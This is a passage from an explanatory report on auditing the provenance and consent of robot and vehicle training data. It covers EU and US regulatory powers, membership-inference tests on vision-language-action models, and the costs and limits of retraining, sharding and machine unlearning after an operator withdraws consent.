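The reviewing model may mark a recording as useful for training, but a separate step applies the laboratory's rules and fills in the "accepted_for_training" field. Only recordings accepted there enter the main training set. The software can accept a recording and still flag it for a person to inspect, and it keeps useful failures in a separate pool. If a person overrules a decision, the software keeps the original decision and records who changed it and what evidence they cited. An auditor can therefore tell whether a bad recording got in through a misreading by the model, a poor rule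 or a human decision.

Before training, the software freezes the list of accepted recordings and their hashes in a "dataset lock", and afterwards it links the trained policy's hash to that lock. It also reports whether the dataset is ready, which stages of the task have too few examples, and where failures cluster. Fixed calculations supply the counts and a language model explains them, so an auditor can check the counts even if the explanation is too optimistic.

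The team tested the review process on 500 recordings of 25 tasks, made with three kinds of robot. Two experts labelled the recordings independently and then resolved their disagreements. Of the 194 recordings the experts rejected, the software admitted four, or 2.1 per cent. When the team simply showed the video to the same AI model, the model admitted 16 per cent. The software also rejected 14 of the 306 recordings the experts had accepted.

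Keeping good records did not noticeably reduce the quality of the robots' work. Policies trained on the software's selection succeeded 92.7 per cent of the time across eight tasks, compared with 93.1 per cent for policies trained on an expert's selection from the same recordings. For a batch of 30 recordings, the human work before training fell from 130 minutes to 54, including about 40 minutes spent operating the robot in both cases. The structured records took up less than a thousandth of the space of the raw data, so the cost of storage is a weak reason for a developer not to keep them.

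These results come from tasks that are clearly visible on camera, mostly on tabletops. The team has not tested the software on large fleets or measured how much the dataset locks contribute on their own. Performance also depends on the AI model. With a smaller model running on the laboratory's own computers, the software admitted 6 of 100 rejected recordings and sent more than a quarter of all recordings to a person.

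For operators, the main gap is that the published record formats list no consent field. *RoboLineage* helps with audits of data quality and use in training, but an auditor who traced a policy back to a raw recording would still have to look elsewhere for the operator's consent. A laboratory could close this gap by adding a consent code to each recording and rejecting any that lack a valid one.

Comparing hashes can reveal that a file has changed since it was first hashed, but a laboratory that controls all the records could replace the files and the hashes together. Giving an outsider the dataset lock's hash before training would expose such a substitution. Outsiders can recalculate the paper's main results from the released labels and sample images, but they would need the laboratory's private videos to check every recording.

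### Datasheets, Croissant and a dashboard for families

Most published datasets come with simpler documentation. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed one format, the datasheet, in *Datasheets for Datasets*. In a datasheet, a dataset's creators answer standard questions in prose about why they created the dataset, how they collected it, whether the people in it consented and whether those people can withdraw. Croissant, which the industry consortium MLCommons released in 2024, is a machine-readable format that describes a dataset's files, structure and licence, and can include the files' hashes. An extension adds fields for how the data was collected and whether it contains sensitive information.

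A datasheet explains a dataset well to someone deciding whether to use it, while Croissant is better at identifying exactly which files that person received. Neither format normally tracks a single clip through redaction, resale and training. A datasheet might accurately describe the consent procedure but omit that 40 of 10,000 forms are missing. Both formats also depend on someone entering the facts honestly.

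*Fostering Robots* (Pablo-Martí and Mir Fernández, 2025) proposes letting the people in the recordings check the data themselves. Families would host a robot for a limited time, much as volunteers raise guide-dog puppies, and use a dashboard to inspect, audit and delete its records. The proposal also includes datasheets, notices for visitors and a log of complaints.

To test redaction, the researchers would put artificial faces and number plates in front of the robot and count how many it failed to hide. Even a small error rate can leave many faces visible. If 10,000 clips each contain 60 frames with a face, a tool that blurs 99 per cent of them leaves 6,000 frames unblurred.

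Pablo-Martí and Mir Fernández have not piloted their proposal, so it is not known whether families would use the dashboard or understand what it showed them. A dashboard also covers only the copies that the company has tracked, which may not include those held by a contractor.

The proposal cites a leak from iRobot, the maker of Roomba vacuum cleaners, as a warning. In 2022, *MIT Technology Review* reported that workers labelling images from iRobot's test machines had posted some of them online, including one of a woman on a toilet. iRobot said that the people using these machines had signed agreements to send it their data. An auditor who checked only those agreements might have found nothing wrong, and would have had to trace the images to the people who labelled them to find the problem.

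### Who can demand an audit

Companies can publish datasheets or invite auditors voluntarily, but under the GDPR, data protection authorities can also audit a company, enter its premises and order it to provide information. A company that relies on consent must be able to prove that the people whose data it uses have consented.

In July 2022, the data protection authority of Lower Saxony fined Volkswagen €1.1 million over a car that recorded traffic to test and train a driver assistance system. Austrian police had stopped the car near Salzburg in 2019 and noticed its cameras. The authority found that signs telling passers-by about the cameras were missing, and that Volkswagen had no data processing contract with the company that drove the car. Volkswagen had also failed to assess the privacy risks beforehand or to document its safeguards properly. The authority did not object to the test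 drives themselves, and its findings concerned notices and paperwork rather than which recordings had ended up in a trained model.

The EU's AI Act treats some autonomous machines as high-risk AI systems. *Article 74*, which the European Commission has published online in its amended form, gives product regulators full access to these systems' documentation and their training, validation and testing data, where they need it for their work. They can see the source code only if they need it to assess compliance and other checks have proved insufficient.

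Many robots and vehicles fall outside this power. The Act's *Annex I* divides product laws into two sections. AI in products covered by Section A, such as medical devices, can be subject to the Act's full requirements. Most of the Act does not apply directly to AI in products covered by Section B, such as cars and drones, and lawmakers are to write similar requirements into the law for each product. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect in July, moved machinery from Section A to Section B and postponed the main deadlines.

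| Machine or software | How the high-risk requirements apply | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Surgical robots that need an independent check | Directly | 2 August 2028 |
| Factory robots and excavators | Through new requirements in machinery law | By 2 August 2028 |
| Cars and lorries | Through future vehicle rules | No fixed deadline |
| Civilian drones | Through future aviation rules | No fixed deadline |
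| Software that evaluates workers' performance | Directly | 2 December 2027 |

The table covers only AI classed as high-risk, which in a product usually means AI with a safety function. The last row could matter to factory workers. If a European employer used head-camera footage to score its staff, the scoring software would probably be high-risk, even if the robot trained on the same footage was not.

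Moving machinery to Section B also weakens the case for inspecting its training data. The Commission must carry over the Act's requirements on data quality and documentation, but it need not carry over the right of access in Article 74. Machinery inspectors can still use their general powers to demand technical documents and data about compliance, though a manufacturer might argue that those powers do not cover its whole archive of demonstrations.

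The July regulation also strengthens the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models. The office can inspect premises, copy data, question staff, appoint independent auditors and order a company to preserve records. It alone supervises systems built on a general-purpose model when the same corporate group developed both, except in some sectors that have their own supervisors. A robot company that builds on its own general-purpose model may therefore still answer to a national authority.

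Public bodies that protect fundamental rights can request documentation through the product regulator when they need it for their work. For example, a body investigating whether surgeons agreed to the use of their recordings might obtain a robot maker's account of where its data came from.

Vehicle safety agencies have strong powers, but for a narrower purpose. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can demand records and inspect companies when it investigates possible defects. In August 2025, it opened an audit into why Tesla had submitted many crash reports months late. That audit examines driving data, but it covers how crashes were reported, not how training clips were collected. If an agency suspected that driving software failed to recognise fallen motorcyclists, it could reasonably ask how many examples the developer had used. Another authority would normally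 be responsible for checking whether the drivers who recorded them had consented.

Customers can get audit rights by contract, and sometimes the law grants them. Under the GDPR, a contractor that labels personal data on behalf of a robot company must let the company inspect its work. A vendor that sells finished recordings usually decides for itself what to collect and why, so the buyer has no automatic right to inspect. The buyer would have to negotiate a contract that requires the vendor to identify earlier sellers, supply a consent code for each clip and let an auditor check a sample of clips against the consent forms. Anyone who resold the clips would need to accept the same terms.

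Buyers have a legal reason to ask where training data came from, since the EDPB expects companies that deploy another developer's model to make an appropriate assessment of whether the developer trained it lawfully. But a buyer that finds forms missing may have to stop using data it has paid for. The cleaner has the greatest interest in the answer, yet is not a party to the sale and usually cannot enforce its terms.

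### Crash recorders and provenance records

Provenance records document where a model's training data came from and what developers did with it. A car's crash recorder doesn't contain this information, though it is sometimes mistaken for an audit trail of the car's software. It records speed and braking, and some automated cars also log when the software was in control. Investigators use these records to work out what happened on the road.

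If an automated car hits a man pushing a bicycle, the recorder might show that the software was in control and did not brake. The provenance records might show that the developer's admission rules had excluded most clips of people pushing bicycles because the labels were ambiguous. That would suggest a cause but not prove it. Engineers would have to restore the clips, retrain the software and test whether it now brakes. Investigators can connect the two sets of records only if they know which software version the car was running.

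The records also differ in whether they can be linked to a person. EU law requires crash recorders to store anonymised data and bars them from recording enough of the vehicle identification number to identify the car. An investigator can study a crash without knowing whose car it was, but a consent audit requires linking each recording to the person who agreed to it.

### Inspecting data without publishing it

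Developers object that audits could expose trade secrets. This objection is serious for a quality audit, because a list of the rare situations a developer is collecting reveals what its software still gets wrong. It is weaker for a consent audit, because the inspector needs consent forms and clip codes but not the trained model or the developer's methods for selecting data.

Developers could protect their secrets by admitting a trusted third party bound to confidentiality. For the kitchen clip, the inspection might work like this:

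1. Before training, the robot company gives the inspector the hash of its complete file list. The hash reveals nothing useful about the clips but would expose a later change to the list.
2. The inspector visits the company and picks clips from the list at random.
3. The keeper of the consent forms confirms whether each clip's code matches a signed form that permits this use.
4. The inspector checks that the policy in the robots on sale has the same hash as the one in the training records.
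5. The inspector publishes the number of clips that passed and the kinds of fault found, but none of the clips.

A dishonest company could leave the worst clips off the list and train on them anyway. The inspector would also need to examine storage and training logs, question engineers, or use paired clips like those the vendor held back. Rerunning the whole training process would be more convincing but often too expensive.

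The choice of inspector matters as much as the procedure. A company that picks and pays its own inspector can hire a more lenient one next year, so it would be better for a regulator to appoint the inspector, as the AI Office can for the systems it supervises. Product regulators under the AI Act must keep what they learn confidential, as inspectors cleared to view military footage would.

Confidentiality should not prevent workers from learning about their own recordings. The inspector could tell the cleaner whether the robot company holds the clip, whether the form permits its use and which released models the company trained on it, without revealing the company's file list or selection rules.

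## Withdrawing consent after a model has been trained

Suppose the cleaner signed the consent form a year ago, now regrets it, and learns from an inspector that the robot company trained two released models on the kitchen clip. Withdrawing consent could mean telling the company to stop recording, to delete the recordings it holds, or to remove their influence from the models. A company can stop recording within a day, but it may have no affordable way to remove what a model learned from the recordings.

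### Stopping, deleting and unlearning

Stopping new recordings is technically simple. A driver changes a setting or a worker takes off a camera. If anything prevents this, it is usually an employer.

Deletion takes more work because the company must find every copy, which requires provenance records. The EDPB's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026) draws on answers that 32 data protection authorities collected from 764 organisations about how they handle deletion requests. Some organisations had trouble removing data from backups, and others relied on ineffective anonymisation instead of deleting the data.

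Copies held by others are harder to delete. The GDPR requires a company to tell recipients about a deletion unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. But a team that has published its data, as HABIT's team plans to, cannot take back copies that people have already downloaded.

Deleting every copy of a recording does not change the models already trained on it. "Machine unlearning" is engineers' term for removing a recording's influence from a model.

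### Why one operator's data has no place of its own in a model

A very simple policy might close a gripper at the average speed of 10,000 demonstrations. An engineer could easily remove 20 demonstrations from it by subtracting their speeds from the total and dividing by 9,980.

A neural network has no such formula. Training repeats a small update many thousands of times:

θ_new = θ_old − η g(θ_old, B)

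Here θ stands for the model's weights, B is a small batch of recordings, g is the direction in which the loss on that batch rises fastest, and η sets the size of the step. The direction g depends on the current weights, which depend on every earlier batch. If the cleaner's clip was in batch 50, it changed the starting point for every later batch. Undoing batch 50's step would therefore not produce the model that training without the clip would have.

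A model can reveal something about its training data. The EDPB (2024) warns that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, where someone could still obtain it. The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes language and image models that regenerate training examples outright. Researchers have also studied a milder leak in robot policies, in which the policy reveals whether a particular recording was in its training set.

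### Testing whether a recording was in the training set

This test is called membership inference. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Membership Inference Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, applied it to three models that turn camera images and written instructions into robot actions. They used four sets of simulated tasks from the LIBERO benchmark. For each set, they trained a model on half of the demonstrations and held out the other half, then tried to tell the two halves apart.

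Their most practical method is to show the model a recorded image and instruction, then compare the model's action with the operator's. A smaller difference suggests that the model was trained on that frame. Another method measures how smoothly the model's actions follow one another over a whole demonstration, without comparing them with the operator's.

The results below are AUCs averaged over the four task sets. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen training example gets a higher familiarity score from the model than a randomly chosen example from outside the training data. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

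| Model | Single frames, by action error | Whole demonstrations, by action error | Whole demonstrations, by smoothness |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| π0-fast | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.61 |
| π0.5 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.57 |

A test can perform well on average and still wrongly flag many frames, so Peng and colleagues also set a stricter threshold, at which the test wrongly flagged only 1 per cent of frames from outside the training data. It still identified 70 per cent of OpenVLA's training frames.

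These methods need no access to a model's parameters, but the tester must be able to feed it recorded images, which the buyer of a finished robot may be unable to do. The models tested were also trained on small datasets repeated many times. For one task set, OpenVLA's training processed 3.2 million frames (25,000 updates of 128 frames each) drawn from 216 demonstrations. A model trained on 10,000 hours of recordings, with only a few passes over them, probably retains less of each clip. Peng and colleagues did not test training on that scale because of the cost.

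Defences worked only partly. Randomly disabling parts of the network while it ran lowered OpenVLA's score for single frames to 0.72, and the robot still completed 67 per cent of its tasks. Adding noise to the actions also reduced the leak, but the robot succeeded much less often because it needs the same precision that reveals the training data to grasp things.

No one seems to have published a comparable measurement on a driving policy in 2025 or 2026. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists membership inference among the threats to a car's vision software. *Privacy Evaluation of Generative Models for Trajectory Generation* (2026) designs tests for models that generate artificial trajectories, not for models that drive. It is therefore unknown whether a customer could detect that a car maker's software was trained on their commute.

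### Retraining, separable parts and edits

The most reliable way to remove a recording's influence is to retrain the model without it. The company deletes the recording, returns to a starting model that was not trained on it, and repeats the training on the remaining data. If the file list is complete, the recording has no influence on the new model. The old model keeps running in any robot whose owner does not install the update.

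Training in separable parts gives the same guarantee as retraining from scratch, with less computation. In the method described in an EDPB guide, engineers divide the dataset into "shards", with each recording in only one of them, and train a separate model on each shard. When someone asks for deletion, they retrain only the model whose shard held that person's data. *VLA-Forget* (Ranjan and Polyzou, 2026) points out that exact methods like this require changes to the training itself, so a company cannot adopt them after the first request arrives.

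Approximate unlearning edits the finished model instead. Engineers might update the model to raise its loss on the withdrawn recordings, or train it to act in the recorded situations as the remaining operators did. A few hundred updates may be enough, but nothing guarantees that the result matches a model that was never trained on the recordings.

### Twenty hours out of 10,000

Suppose 500 operators each recorded 20 hours, training on all 10,000 hours cost €500,000, and one operator then withdraws consent. This example uses an invented price and assumes that the cost of training is proportional to the hours.

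| Method | What the company does | Computing cost | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | Trains a new model on 9,980 hours | €499,000 | No influence, if the records are complete |
| 100 shards, each operator's hours kept together | Retrains one shard on its remaining 80 hours | €4,000 | The same |
| 100 shards, clips assigned at random | Retrains practically every shard | About €499,000 | The same |
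| Approximate unlearning | Runs a few hundred corrective updates | €1,000, plus testing | None |

Random assignment fails because an operator's 20 hours make 1,200 one-minute clips, which will almost certainly end up spread across every shard. The chance that a particular shard holds none of them is 0.99¹²⁰⁰, or about six in a million. Keeping an operator's clips together in one shard avoids this, but the company must then record whose clips they are.

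Sharding may also make the robot perform worse. Each of the 100 models learns from only 100 hours of data, and the system has to combine their actions. If half the models would steer left around a parked van and half would steer right, averaging their actions would steer the robot into the van.

The cost of fully retraining a small policy is a poor reason not to remove withdrawn data. Each of Peng and colleagues' training runs on OpenVLA took 17 to 28 hours on four graphics processors. At an assumed rental price of $2 per processor per hour, a rerun would cost $136 to $224. A company that adapts an existing model with a few hundred demonstrations could afford to repeat the adaptation after every withdrawal, but this would not remove anything the original model had learned from other people's recordings.

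### Why an edit is hard to check

A company that retrains its model without the withdrawn recordings can show an inspector the new file list and the training log. Such records can't prove removal for an edited model, because the recordings were in its training set. The company would instead have to show that the edited model resembles one trained without them. That requires training the second model, which is the expense the edit was supposed to avoid.

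In *Rethinking Demonstration Unlearning in Imitation Learning for Robotics*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested unlearning on a real robot arm. They recorded 130 demonstrations of placing a cup and treated 30 of them as withdrawn. Those 30 taught the arm to let go in the wrong spot, which knocked the cup over.

A small policy trained on all the demonstrations succeeded in 5 of 20 attempts, while one retrained without the 30 withdrawn demonstrations succeeded every time. An edit that redirected the arm towards the good demonstrations raised the original policy's successes to 18. However, a membership test still separated the withdrawn demonstrations perfectly from others, with an AUC of 1.000, the same as before the edit. The retrained policies averaged 0.639 on the same test, which the team says is above 0.5 because there were few demonstrations. The edit had corrected the short stretch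 in which the arm released the cup, but the policy retained the rest of each withdrawn demonstration as strongly as before.

Running the training backwards failed differently. At the largest dose, the membership ranking fell to 0.533, a good result on its own, but the policy's error on the withdrawn demonstrations was 1.83 times that of a retrained policy. An auditor could therefore tell that someone had tampered with the altered policy, and its behaviour had moved further from that of the retrained one. When the team repeated the procedure on two other copies of the original policy, the ranking stayed high, at 0.913 and 0.863.

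Redirecting π0.5, a vision-language-action model in the experiment, raised its successes from 2 to 17 out of 20, but its membership score again stayed at 1.000. These trials are few, and the withdrawn demonstrations were deliberately bad. If an ordinary, competent operator withdrew 20 hours out of 10,000, the robot would probably behave the same after a perfect deletion, so watching it work would reveal even less about whether the data had been deleted.

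Retrained policies also differ by chance, so one is not enough for a comparison. Li and colleagues trained 19, and every edited version of the small policy they audited was more unusual than all of them. With 19 comparisons, the probability of that happening by chance is 1 in 20. In the 10,000-hour example, 19 retrainings would cost about €9.5 million, to check an edit that cost €1,000. Even then, the audit can only show that a deletion failed, because a policy that passed might still fail a better test.

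*VLA-Forget* aims instead to remove an unwanted behaviour, such as grasping the red cup when told to pick up the blue one. On OpenVLA, it scored 93 on a measure of forgetting, the same as plain backwards training, but kept task success at 78 per cent instead of 40. Ranjan and Polyzou state that it does not provide certified erasure. The method suits a developer correcting a fault better than an operator withdrawing consent, since an operator's clips rarely contain one distinct behaviour to remove.

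### The right to erasure

Article 17 of the GDPR gives people a right to erasure on six grounds. One applies when someone withdraws consent and the company has no other legal ground for using the data, and another when the company used the data unlawfully. Exceptions include legal claims and research that deletion would seriously impair. The cleaner, who consented, can therefore have the clip deleted. A studio's paid demonstrator, recorded under an employment contract, has no consent to withdraw and would need one of the other grounds.

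Whether the right extends to the model depends on whether the model contains personal data. The EDPB considers a model anonymous only if the likelihood of obtaining personal data from it, by direct extraction or through queries, is insignificant for every person in the training data. It mentions membership inference as a realistic way to get information from a model. A developer whose policy leaked as much as those in Peng and colleagues' tests would struggle to meet that standard. The developer could answer that membership inference works only for someone who already has the recording, and reveals only that the developer used it. The EDPB leaves national authorities to decide such disputes case by case.

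A developer that never had a legal ground for processing the data is in a worse position. Authorities can fine the developer, suspend the processing or order it to erase the unlawful part of the dataset. If that is not possible, they can order it to erase the whole dataset, the model or both. Any order must be proportionate, and an authority may take into account that the developer could retrain. Destroying a model trained on 10,000 hours of data because of 20 of those hours would be hard to justify, but the case would be much stronger if a vendor had filmed all 500 operators without a legal ground.

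A developer may still be able to use an unlawfully trained model by showing that the model is anonymous. A&O Shearman's *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development* summarises the EDPB's view that unlawful training should not affect the lawfulness of using a model if that use involves no personal data. The operators could then object to how the company trained the model, but not to the robots running it.

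### American orders to delete models

In the United States, the FTC has ordered companies to delete models as a remedy for deceiving consumers. It first moved toward this remedy in 2019, against Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that harvested Facebook data. The standard example is its January 2021 settlement with Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app. According to Akin Gump's *FTC Requires Company to Delete Proprietary Algorithm*, the agency alleged that Everalbum had promised to delete the photos of users who deactivated their accounts but kept them indefinitely.

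The order gave Everalbum 90 days to destroy any models or algorithms it had developed "in whole or in part" with improperly obtained data. Mintz (2024) reports that the company, by then called Paravision, confirmed a year later that it had done so. Mintz also counts three further settlements of this kind by January 2024.

The FTC's 2023 case against Ring, Amazon's home camera company, involved data more like operator data. The agency alleged that Ring had used customers' videos to train algorithms without the customers' consent, and Ring had to delete models derived from videos it had reviewed unlawfully. Later that year, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed to delete facial recognition algorithms built from pictures of its shoppers.

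In March 2026, the FTC settled with the dating site OkCupid, which had given about three million users' photos to the facial recognition company Clarifai in 2014. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* notes that the settlement carried no fine and that the agency did not accuse Clarifai of wrongdoing. Clarifai certified to the FTC that it had deleted the photos. It told the office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan that it had also deleted the models trained on them, according to PetaPixel's *AI Facial Recognition Firm Deletes Millions of OkCupid User Photos* (2026).

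The FTC may order model deletion less often in future. Krawiec's *The FTC Enters New Chapter in Its Approach to Artificial Intelligence* describes how the White House told the FTC to review earlier orders that "unduly burden AI innovation", and how the FTC set aside its order against Rytr, a company that sold an AI writing tool, in December 2025. That order had not required Rytr to delete a model.

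The Everalbum order is worded more harshly than European practice is likely to be, since a single improper photo could require a company to delete a whole model. But the order punishes a company for how it obtained or kept the data, so an operator who agreed on honest terms and later changed their mind could not rely on it.

### Is consent that cannot be withdrawn still consent?

Some operators will find all this beside the point. They were told that they could withdraw, and the robot still folds shirts the way they showed it. Their objection can be set out like this:

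1. Consent to a continuing use of someone's data is valid only if the person can end that use.
2. A company that runs a policy continues to use the recordings it trained the policy on.
3. The company can end that use only by retraining the policy or taking it out of service.
4. The company will do neither when one operator withdraws.
5. The operator's agreement to the training was therefore never valid consent.

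The GDPR supports the first premise, since it allows people to withdraw consent at any time. Outside data protection, people can consent to some things they cannot reverse. A kidney donor cannot demand the kidney back, but the consent is still valid because the donor knew the choice was final. A company that plans to keep its models should likewise tell operators so before recording starts, rather than promise that they can "withdraw at any time".

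Most of the disagreement is about the second premise. Companies can reply that past lawful use stays lawful, and that training ended before the operator withdrew consent. They can compare the trained policy to an apprentice who watched the operator for a week and cannot be made to forget it.

The reply is good if the policy holds only general skill. It is weaker if an outsider can detect that the operator's recordings were used in training, because information about those recordings then remains in a product that the company copies and sells. The membership tests suggest that this is a problem for policies trained repeatedly on a few hundred demonstrations. Nobody has published a test that would settle whether it is also a problem when the operator's recordings make up 20 hours out of 10,000.

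The third and fourth premises describe costs and decisions, which can change. If the company had kept each operator's hours in one shard, it could honour a withdrawal for €4,000, and the objection would no longer be persuasive. If a company chose a cheaper design and then claims that deletion is impossible, it is relying on a difficulty it created.

### Cut-off dates, new versions and payment

For companies that cannot remove the influence of an operator's data from a trained model, the simplest commitment firmer than a promise to delete is a cut-off date for withdrawal. Each training run uses a fixed list of files, so a company can keep an operator's data out of the model at almost no cost if the operator withdraws before the company fixes the list. The company could adopt the two-month pause suggested for the delivery firm and remind operators a week before it ends.

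If an operator withdraws after the cut-off, the company could delete the recordings and leave them out of the next version. If ten of the 500 operators withdrew on different days in one year, retraining each time would cost nearly €5 million. Training a single new version without any of their recordings would cost €490,000, and the company may have planned one anyway. This would remove the recordings' influence only if the new version starts from a model that was never trained on them. Many developers save money by starting from the previous version's parameters, which would carry over that influence. Using the old model to label or generate training data could also carry it over, in a way that is harder to notice.

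Operators also need to know when the company will retire the old version. Otherwise, some robots may never be updated and may still be running it ten years after the new one is released.

Payment can compensate operators while a model trained on their recordings remains on sale. At €2 a year for each recorded hour, each of the 500 operators would receive €40 a year, a total of €20,000, which is far less than the cost of retraining. The company should pay all of them, because paying only those who withdraw would give everyone a reason to withdraw. Payment is a reasonable answer to an operator who feels underpaid, but it does little for one who withdrew because the company began selling the model for use in weapons. That operator would need a contract that obliges the company to take the old model out of service.
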